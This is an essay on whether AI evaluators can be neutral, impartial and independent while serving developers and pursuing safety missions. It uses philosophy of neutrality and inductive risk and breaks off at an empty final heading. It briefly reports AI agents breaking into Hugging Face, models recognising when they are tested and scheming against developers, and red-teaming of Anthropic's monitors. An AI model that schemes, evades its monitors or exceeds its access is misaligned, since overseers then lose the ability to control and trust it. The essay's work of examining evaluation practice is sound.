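# Whether professional neutrality is coherent for AI evaluators and safety researchers

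## AI evaluators, their clients and their claims to neutrality

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or the safety practices of the company developing it, and reports the findings. Executives read these reports when deciding whether to release a model, and officials read them to learn what the technology can do. Many evaluators describe their work as technical, independent or impartial. Many also hope it will lower the chance of AI doing great harm, and evaluators outside the AI companies depend on those companies for access to the systems they test. Engineers, statisticians, forecasters and security researchers have long had to work out whether such commitments are compatible, what they owe a client, and when they may refuse one or speak out. These questions became pressing for AI evaluators in the autumn of 2026, when several leading American AI companies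 promised to give outside evaluators access.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a way an AI system might cause harm. A team might ask whether a model's coding ability could help someone attack a power grid. The team then writes a risk model, which traces the steps from the ability to the harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this procedure. It is a guide written by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, in its first year. The institute holds that nobody can turn a test result into an assessment of risk without a risk model. The team also picks a capability threshold, a level of ability that signals severe risk and should trigger protective measures. Ideally, the team decides in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

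The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Red teamers, who are specialists in the relevant field, try to draw dangerous help out of the model or get past its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with tests that take a few days. It would go on to a week or two of manual work, and then to several weeks of expert study, only if the earlier results looked worrying.

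A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Testers therefore reword their prompts, add tools, train the model further or break its safeguards. The institute conceded that it was still far from able to claim that it brings out as much of a model's ability as a well-motivated attacker would.

Newer evaluations examine the company as well as the model. According to *Updates*, a list of work by the nonprofit evaluator METR, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Evaluators may also review a company's report on its own risks. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had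 on July 15 was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Developers use findings like these to judge whether their safeguards are good enough to release a model or let their own staff use it. Governments use them to prepare, and campaigners use them to argue for laws. For example, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models led some in the field to call for regulation of the practice.

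A good evaluation result does not certify that an AI system is safe. The British institute judged the science too young for that, and about two years later the science of the gravest risks had not matured much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She added that companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

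### Who does the work, and for whom

An AI developer's own safety staff know how the company trained the model and can test it at any stage. Their employer is also their client. Its managers are the first to rely on their findings, though outsiders rely on them too once the company publishes a risk report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, says outside assessment can complement this internal work but cannot replace it. In its view, outsiders add independence of method, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective.

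A third-party evaluator is anyone who evaluates a company's systems from outside the company. "Client" here means the company or government that commissions an evaluation or grants the access needed for one, whether or not it pays. If the term covered only those who pay, the best-known third-party evaluator would have almost no clients.

That evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023. METR studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund nearly all of its work, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.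 It takes no funding from AI companies, but they give it access to models and a significant amount of free usage, and in that sense they are its clients. METR intends its work for a wider audience, publishing "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions."

Apollo Research is a commercial evaluator that specialises in scheming, which is when a model covertly works against the intentions of the people who built it. Its client is the developer that gives it access, and Apollo is open about what the client gets. A developer often cannot publish the evidence that would support its safety claims. An independent third party can examine that evidence and report only the conclusion, "thus lending credibility to the developers' claims." The developer and everyone it hopes to convince then rely on the result. Apollo also advertises a product, Watcher, on the website where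 it publishes its research. Other firms work more like ordinary contractors. Goodfire, which analyses what goes on inside AI models, began work at OpenAI in November 2026, with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for its findings.

Governments have evaluators of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, exists to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable systems of their time. Ministers and officials are its client and the main users of its results. But the institute also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, so by the definition above the developers are its clients too. They use its feedback to repair their safeguards. The equivalent US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests companies'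 models for the government. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names CAISI, METR and Apollo Research as evaluators without enough time or model access to test rigorously.

The four groups are not entirely separate. The UK institute both funds METR and partners with it, and METR earns a small income by giving technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

### Evaluators move inside the companies

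For several years, third-party evaluators mostly saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release, and under loose arrangements. METR used to say that it had helped companies "pilot some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*). METR has since attempted more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally.

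In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gave other reasons for starting evaluation earlier. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the danger depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators needed the same access as employees. It had an interest in that conclusion, since it was preparing to do such work, but its point about timing is valid regardless.

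The incidents also led some people to want evaluators to check whether AI companies kept any promises they made one another to slow down. Cotra writes that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders were arguing for slower development overall.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges quotes this proposal at the start of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), an essay that answers its title with "No." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on September 12, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI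 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). By September 22, OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

That September, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described evaluators as "a new class of professionals". On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety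 Accord* (2026), the six companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish their work. The order is also a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month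 before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check.

The most substantial access so far is METR's at Anthropic. Its staff there are embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

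Two of METR's reviews illustrate the difference. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, using only Anthropic's internal risk report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the November review of automated research, METR had a private version of the same report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not made public.

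OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot programme for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

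Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access did not match the promise.

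### What evaluators say about themselves

Evaluators state their aims openly. METR says its "highest priority" is for its assessments of companies to be "accurate and impartial". On the same page, it says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about advanced AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and how to anticipate the next one.

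The AI Security Institute makes a similar pair of claims. It says that third-party evaluations will often have "legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts ...". In the next item of the same list, it describes the evaluator as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". Apollo offers developers credibility, which it can supply only while other people believe that it would have reported any bad news.

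These statements do not appear to contradict one another. A doctor can want a patient to live and still read the scan correctly, and a building inspector can be on good terms with a builder. But unlike a doctor examining a tumour, METR needs permission from the subject of its examination, Anthropic. METR also hopes that its findings there will help prevent a catastrophe, and it promises to judge the company impartially. Can one body serve clients, pursue that mission and be neutral?

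## What neutrality means, and what would make it incoherent

Someone could ask METR to be neutral in its reasons for judging AI companies, in how it judges them, or in the effects of its findings when a company, a regulator or a campaigner uses them. Political philosophers have long argued over which kind of neutrality a government owes its citizens, and their distinctions carry over to evaluators fairly well.

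### Reasons, treatment and effects

Philosophers ask whether a liberal state should be neutral between "conceptions of the good", meaning its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, divides a government decision into the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its expected effects, and people have looked for neutrality in each.

Neutrality of intentions comes in two versions. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy rests on a judgement about how valuable some conception is. Patten objects that both versions count too many policies as neutral. Suppose legislators establish a national church only because they expect citizens to accept the state's authority more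 readily if the state associates itself with the majority's religion. They have no view on whether the church's teaching is true. Their aim and justification are both neutral by these definitions, even though establishing an official church is a clear departure from neutrality.

Neutrality of effects has the opposite fault, because almost every policy violates it. A state violates it when a policy makes one conception of the good more successful, measured against an appropriate baseline, and the state does not give the rivals equal help. Basic liberties, for example, make it harder for a boring way of life to keep its followers, because people are free to leave. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) quotes John Rawls, the American theorist of liberalism, as calling neutrality of effects "undoubtedly impossible".

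Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which is judged by what the state gives each side, not by how well each side then does. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any group for any team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so softball flourishes and the cricketers never have enough players for a game. The authority has still treated both groups alike, because everyone has the same right to use the field.

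In AI evaluation, neutrality of aim means not acting in order to favour one side of a dispute, such as the dispute over whether to slow AI development. Neutrality of effect means not in fact helping one side more than another. Patten's neutrality of treatment is closest to impartiality, which means judging by the same standards whoever gains or loses from the result. Nine countries and the European Union give a practical version of impartiality in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but they may vary the prompts to bring out what each model can do, so equal standards do not always require identical procedures.

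### Values in the conduct of science

Philosophers of science have drawn similar distinctions. Lacey (1999), in *Values and the Conduct of Science*, starts from what he calls the "no-values" principle, that moral and social values should play no role in choosing theories or in setting the direction of fundamental research. He accepts the principle for choosing theories but thinks it is impossible to follow when setting the direction of research. Wanting theories that the evidence supports well does not settle which questions to ask or which evidence to collect, so scientists have to decide on other grounds, often social values.

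Lacey's example is farming. One scientist asks how to get the largest possible crop under conditions that farmers can copy widely. Another asks how to grow a crop so that everyone in the region eats well and the land stays healthy. Researchers may properly choose between these questions based on their values. Once research is under way, they may decide which answer to accept based only on the data and what Lacey calls cognitive values, such as a theory's power to predict and explain.

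In his book of the same year, Lacey divides the idea of value-free science into three parts:

- Impartiality: scientists accept a theory if, and only if, it shows the cognitive values to a high degree in relation to the data, by the most rigorous standards available.
- Neutrality: whatever viable set of values people hold, some accepted theories exist that they can apply to further those values.
- Autonomy: scientists pursue impartiality and neutrality without outside direction, and in particular without direction from moral or social values.

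Lacey applies neutrality to the whole body of accepted theories. A science can be neutral even if one of its findings helps only agribusiness, provided that other findings serve people with other values. This is much easier to achieve than making every act neutral in its effects.

Lacey's impartiality is close to the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Impartiality in the ordinary sense is different. Imagine an evaluator who declares a model dangerous on fairly weak evidence, because she thinks that missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. If she treats every company this way, she is impartial, but a moral judgement has helped to decide what counts as enough evidence. (Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or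 rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.)

Independence is freedom from control, payment or ties that could bias an evaluator's judgement. Unlike impartiality, it describes the evaluator's position rather than their conduct.

### Three evaluators

Suppose a company that sells hiring software pays a firm to test it. The company cares most about not missing strong candidates, so the firm measures how many of them the software finds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses a very similar example when it advises evaluators to consider the business objectives of private clients. The firm fixes its scoring criteria beforehand, applies them and correctly reports that the software does badly. The firm is impartial but not independent. Outsiders can see the payment but not the scoring, so they may have good reason to doubt the firm, though their doubt does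 not make its judgement partial.

Suppose an evaluator accepts no money from anyone and wants AI development to stop. She tests models in the hope that the results will persuade legislators, so she lacks neutrality of aim. But she publishes her pass mark before she starts, holds every company to it and reports the models that pass. In Lacey's terms, she uses her values to choose the question and the data to answer it. Lacey recommends that when an accepted theory fits a researcher's own outlook, the researcher should examine with special rigour why rival theories were rejected. The evaluator could apply this advice by asking a colleague who disagrees with her to try to explain away an alarming result before she reports it.

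Another evaluator has no ties to the industry, no money at stake and no opinions about AI, so he seems about as independent as anyone could be. He tests whatever the client suggests, and the client suggests tests that it expects its model to pass. He could refuse but never does. His aim is neutral and his scoring is impartial, but the effect of his work is to give the client good marks. He also lacks autonomy in Lacey's sense, because someone else directs his research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* mentions "methodological independence", which presumably means that assessors develop their methods separately from the developer. He lacks this too, though the paid firm could have it.

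### What "incoherent" could mean

A critic who calls neutrality incoherent might mean that the demand for it contradicts itself. The legal scholar Michael Perry comes close to saying this in passages that Iwasa (2010) quotes with approval in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Perry argues that nobody can justify neutral politics neutrally, because arguing for it already means preferring one conception of politics to others, such as theocracy. If neutrality required a neutral justification, anyone who defended it would violate it.

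Patten answers that neutrality can be a "downstream" value, one that people adopt in a limited area for reasons that are not neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. In the 1967 Kalven Report, a University of Chicago committee advised the university to keep out of political disputes because taking sides might interfere with its members' freedom to do so. As Dea recounts in *When Should Universities Take a Stand?*, the committee made an exception for threats to free inquiry itself, about which it did not need to be neutral.

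METR's mission and its promise of impartiality can be compatible in the same way. If the world needs accurate and impartial assessments to avoid catastrophe, the mission is a reason to be impartial. The two could still conflict when a slanted report looked likely to do more good than a fair one. Evaluators can take precautions against this conflict of motives, and it would not make the promise self-contradictory.

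A critic might instead mean that no conduct could satisfy the demand for neutrality. Iwasa illustrates this with an example in which the state is neutral only if the amount it provides of something is equally far from what each person wants. If one citizen wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is 5 away from both. But if a third citizen wants 1, no number is equally far from all three wishes, so the state can no longer be neutral under the same definition. It could make the distances nearly equal in proportion by providing 1,000, which is 1,004, 999 and 994 away from the three wishes, but nobody wants that amount.

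The critic might also be objecting that the demand gives no guidance, so that someone told only to "be neutral" would not know what to do. This is the main worry of the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument Iwasa sets out. Under Raz's strict notion, "principled neutrality", a person who can affect the fortunes of two parties must help or hinder them equally, and must do so because the effect is equal. (If the effect is equal for some other reason, Raz calls it "by-product neutrality".) Raz considers Uruguay during a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay had no relations with either country, but suppose it could have sold a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If refusing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start selling in order to be neutral, yet in the ordinary sense of the word, selling would have violated neutrality. Raz concluded that whether an act is neutral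 depends on the baseline one compares it with, that different baselines are always available, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one.

All of these are more serious problems than being hard to meet. When a demand is merely hard, people can say what success would look like and tell a better attempt from a worse one. The value-free ideal may be merely hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* notes that it is a reasonable ideal only if scientists can attain it to some degree, and dos Reis, in *Valores na Ciência*, describes Lacey's impartiality as a "regulative ideal", one that guides practice. A laboratory that hides company names from its graders has moved closer to impartiality even if some favouritism remains.

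In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that chatbots cannot be completely neutral when they discuss politics. But they follow Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose ways to approximate it. Iwasa, however, credits Raz with the view that a state cannot even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. These readings of Raz could both be right, since degrees of neutrality mean little without a baseline to measure them from. Fisher and colleagues also note that consequences are uncertain and that nobody can fully know another person's intent, which makes neutrality hard to check but does not prevent anyone from being neutral.

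### Whether silence is neutral

One argument aims to show that evaluators can never be neutral in effect, whatever they do:

1. An evaluator with an important result must either publish it or withhold it.
2. Publishing shifts a decision, such as whether to release a model, towards one side.
3. Withholding shifts the decision towards the other side.
4. An act that shifts a decision towards one side is not neutral in effect.
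5. So neither option is neutral in effect.

The premise that an evaluator has only two options is too simple, but its defenders can repair it by adding more options. An evaluator might tell only a regulator, delay for a month, or publish the data without a conclusion, and each of these would probably shift the decision as well. The premise about publishing is true of most results that people would bother to argue over, though not of results that surprise nobody.

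The problem is in premise 3, which uses a different baseline from premise 2. Suppose a company is 80% likely to release a model if the evaluator stays silent and 30% likely if the evaluator publishes. If the baseline is a world in which the evaluator never ran the test, publishing lowers the chance of release by 50 percentage points and withholding doesn't change it. If the baseline is a world in which the evaluator publishes, withholding raises the chance by 50 points and publishing doesn't change it. Each premise sounds right because the baseline changes between them. With either baseline held fixed, one of the two options is neutral in effect, though the evaluator's choice still affects the chance of release.

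The argument holds again when people know about the test. If everyone knows that an evaluator has examined a model, they may take its silence as an all-clear, and the chance of release might rise from 80% to 90%. Speaking and staying silent then both shift the decision, even compared with a world without the test. An evaluator's reputation can strengthen the effect of its silence. I-CONnect's *Political Neutrality in Education Part II* argues that nobody should equate silence with neutrality when an institution's commitments are already plain, as with a Catholic university in a debate about reproductive rights. Similarly, people who know how much METR worries about losing control of AI might find its silence especially reassuring. They could be wrong, because an evaluator may be silent only because its contract forbids it to speak. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey 2018) criticises the leading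 account of what listeners may infer from silence for assuming ideal conditions.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as helping a side. The philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. If he refuses, the older and stronger child will win. Fisher and colleagues, citing Iwasa, write that inaction favours the stronger side, but Iwasa claims only that not helping is sometimes non-neutral. Raz thought that the father who stays out is neutral but unfair to the weaker child. If Raz is right, some complaints about an evaluator's silence are really about fairness, while others are about guilt. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* discusses people who know of wrongdoing in their organisation and stay silent, and who may share the blame for it. To show that an evaluator was complicit, a critic would need to show more than that its silence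 had an effect.

Evaluators might escape the problem of shifting baselines if they could settle on one. Raz's critic Wojciech Sadurski suggested basing it on what the parties could rationally expect. Ethiopia and Somalia had no reason to expect supplies from Uruguay when they went to war, so on this view Uruguay hindered neither by not sending any. Iwasa replies that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances, depending on what they assume.

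A public rule answers much of that reply. If an evaluator announces before testing that it will publish every result after 60 days, good or bad, everybody has the same expectation. Publication becomes the baseline, and the evaluator has to justify withholding a result. Some security researchers follow a similar rule when they set fixed deadlines for disclosing software flaws. A public rule also gives the evaluator the guidance that Raz found missing. It hurts a company with a dangerous model far more than a company with a safe one, just as the open field favoured softball, but it treats the two companies equally.

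The rule does not settle every question, because someone has to choose it. An evaluator could instead announce that it will keep every result private. That rule would also be fixed in advance and the same for all, and it would leave each decision with the company. Dea's criticism of universities has some force here. She calls institutional neutrality at best a useful fiction and at worst a way of hiding commitments and reinforcing the status quo. To choose between the two rules, an evaluator has to say whom its work is for. If the public needs to know what AI systems can do, that is a good reason to publish. The reason is not neutral, but on Patten's account it does not have to be.

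The evaluator must also keep to the rule after seeing the results. If it might drop the rule when a finding was awkward, companies and campaigners could no longer rely on it, and each decision to publish would again be a decision about whom to help.

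## Whether a verdict on risk can be free of values

An evaluator can announce in advance when it will publish, but it still has to decide what to conclude. Tests rarely prove that an AI system is dangerous and never prove that it is safe, so at some point a person has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a verdict. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can make that judgment without drawing on moral values.

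### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) He began by setting aside some weaker arguments for the same conclusion. Scientists choose their problems according to their values, for instance, but that choice comes before the scientific work, so a defender of value-free science can happily admit it. Scientists also have personal biases, but a defender can say that good scientists try to keep these out. Rudner wanted to show that values are part of the scientific method even when someone follows it perfectly. His argument runs as follows:

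1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

In Rudner's examples, people should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be for the Manhattan Project's scientists to set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form.

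Few AI evaluators would dispute the second premise, since they know how hard it is to interpret a low test score. The fourth premise seems easier to challenge, because a scientist could apply one standard to everything and never think about the consequences. Many scientists do roughly this when they use the conventional 5% level of statistical significance. But such levels have no rigid theoretical justification, according to a statistics textbook that Rudner quoted. Someone who uses the same level for toxic drugs and belt buckles has accepted the same risk of error for both, which has moral consequences even if they never considered them. Most of the later debate has been about the first premise.

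### From costs to a threshold

Rudner gave no formula for how sure is sure enough, but one is easy to derive. Suppose an evaluator must call an AI system either safe or unsafe, and people will act on the verdict. Let p be the probability that the system would cause harm. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, which is calling a harmless system unsafe, and M the loss from a missed danger, which is calling a harmful system safe. Assume that correct verdicts bring no loss.

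The usual rule for such choices, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion, is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Calling the system unsafe is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Calling it safe is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is pM. The evaluator should therefore call the system unsafe when

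pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so

p > F/(F + M).

Only the ratio of M to F matters, so evaluators don't have to say how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms, only how many times worse it would be than a false alarm. Two evaluators might see the same evidence and agree that the probability of harm is 5%, but one thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad.

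| | M = 9F | M = 99F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of "safe" | 0.05 × 9F = 0.45F | 0.05 × 99F = 4.95F |
| Expected cost of "unsafe" | 0.95F | 0.95F |
| Threshold, F/(F + M) | 10% | 1% |
| Verdict at 5% | Safe | Unsafe |

The two evaluators agree on the facts about the system, and neither has made a reasoning error. Their values affect the verdict only when the probability of danger is between 1% and 10%, so they would agree if it were 0.5% or 20%. At 5%, the verdict depends on whether an evaluator considers a missed danger more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

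The formula needs a probability, and an evaluator may not have one she can defend. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning any number. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of saying "safe" is a missed danger (M), and the worst outcome of saying "unsafe" is a false alarm (F). Without relying on a test, an evaluator using minimax would call a system unsafe whenever M is worse than F, however unlikely the danger is. Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism." An evaluator who used it this way would have little reason to test anything, because her values would already determine the verdict.

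### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgements, and for that reason he denied that accepting hypotheses is their job. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and is deciding whether to accept that the batch is free of active virus. She needs to be surer if the vaccine is for children than if it is for pet monkeys, but she can't tell from the hypothesis who will receive it. How much harm a mistake would do depends on what people do with the answer, and they may use it in many ways. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act.

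AI evaluators have good reason to report probabilities instead of calling models safe or unsafe. A model might be safe enough for fifty engineers to use under close monitoring and still be too dangerous to release to everyone. A reported 5% probability of serious harm is useful for both decisions, but the word "safe" could mislead someone about at least one of them. The consequences of a false alarm also vary. An evaluator might reasonably call a model unsafe at a probability of 1% if the result is two more weeks of testing, but wait for 30% if the result is scrapping the model.

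Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that the probability of a hypothesis is p is to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is p. The scientist would then need to decide whether the evidence for this second hypothesis was strong enough. This argument does not always hold, because a person can be 60% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But it is stronger when she has to write the figure down. An evaluator whose confidence is vague might report "5%", "between 1% and 10%" or "low", and readers will act differently on each.

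Isaac Levi disagreed with both of them in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a claim as true is different from acting on it for a particular purpose. A chemist can believe that a drug is pure and still refuse to bottle it without another test. Levi thought that the rules of inference scientists share determine how cautious they should be in accepting claims. A scientist may make a value judgement by committing herself to those rules, but after that she needs no further value judgements to decide what to accept.

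Levi's position would suit an evaluator that promises to be impartial, because its staff could all apply the rules of their profession and set aside their own fears. But the profession has few such rules. There is no agreed standard for how much evidence shows that a model is not scheming, and, as Cotra points out, the science has no settled methods. Evaluators also give most of their verdicts to people who are about to act on them, which makes Levi's distinction between believing and acting harder to maintain.

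### Values in the handling of evidence

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that the problem begins well before the final verdict. In one of her cases, which concerns the toxic industrial by-product dioxin, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting borderline growths as cancerous rather than harmless makes dioxin look more dangerous. Either choice will produce some errors, and the two kinds of error harm different people.

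An AI agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone may be working against its instructions or may just be confused. How graders classify such borderline cases affects the measured rate of misbehaviour, and therefore the probability that the evaluator reports. So an evaluator who follows Jeffrey and reports only a probability may already have made value judgements in reaching it.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limited the influence of values by distinguishing two roles for them. Values have a direct role when they are the reason for a choice, and an indirect role when they only help decide how much uncertainty is tolerable. She allows a direct role in choosing what to study and in ruling out unethical experiments, but not in deciding what the evidence shows. An evaluator who calls a model dangerous because this might persuade legislators to act has given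 her values a direct role in the verdict, while one who flags a model at 2% because a missed danger would be terrible has given them an indirect role. In terms of the formula, Douglas lets values move the threshold but does not let anyone change p to get a result they want.

The distinction is good but hard to follow at every stage of a long evaluation. Suppose an evaluator leans towards caution when classifying transcripts, again when guessing how much of the model's ability the tests missed, and again when estimating how an attacker would use the model. If each decision doubles her estimate, a 1% probability becomes 8%. If she then applies a low threshold because missed dangers are so bad, she has counted the same worry four times. Each decision could pass as an indirect use of values, but together they would produce a verdict she might not endorse if she saw the whole calculation. It seems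 better to make the estimates as accurate as possible and put all the caution into the threshold, where readers can see it.

### Hedging and public advice

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal against Rudner and Douglas in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He proposed that scientists hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains. An evaluator could report that a model failed to break into a bank's computers in 200 attempts with a particular set of tools, or that it might succeed if an attacker improved those tools, rather than claim that it cannot break in. A critic will object that someone still has to decide which doubts are reasonable. But Betz argued that everyone already treats some claims as certain in every practical decision, even when a mistake would be disastrous, and that a scientist can rely on equally secure claims without taking sides in any moral dispute.

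Hedging works, but a hedged claim is often less useful. An official who must decide by Friday whether to object to a release will get little help from a list of conditional statements. She will ask what the evaluator thinks overall, and the answer will probably be open to reasonable doubt.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that science advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements. She revises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists report results. She also repairs his answer to the proposal that they report only probabilities, by separating private decisions from public ones. An adviser chooses what she tells a minister, even if her private beliefs are not up to her. If official guidance reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, an adviser whose confidence hovers around 90% has to choose between that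 phrase and a weaker one, and her choice could affect what the minister does.

Stephen John argues in *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015) that scientists who address the public should keep to a fixed, high standard of evidence, so that people with very different values can all rely on what they assert. A private adviser can find out what her client cares about and adjust her standard accordingly, but a scientist speaking to millions of people cannot, because their values differ.

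John's rule would make an evaluator's positive claims trustworthy, but it is dangerous when applied to warnings. If an evaluator says a system is dangerous only when she is 95% sure, readers who would want to act on a 1% chance of danger get no warning when the chance is 5%, or even 50%, and may take her silence as good news. She can avoid this by reserving plain assertions for what she is very sure of and reporting smaller probabilities as probabilities, though other people may drop those qualifications when they repeat her findings.

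### METR's verdict on Anthropic

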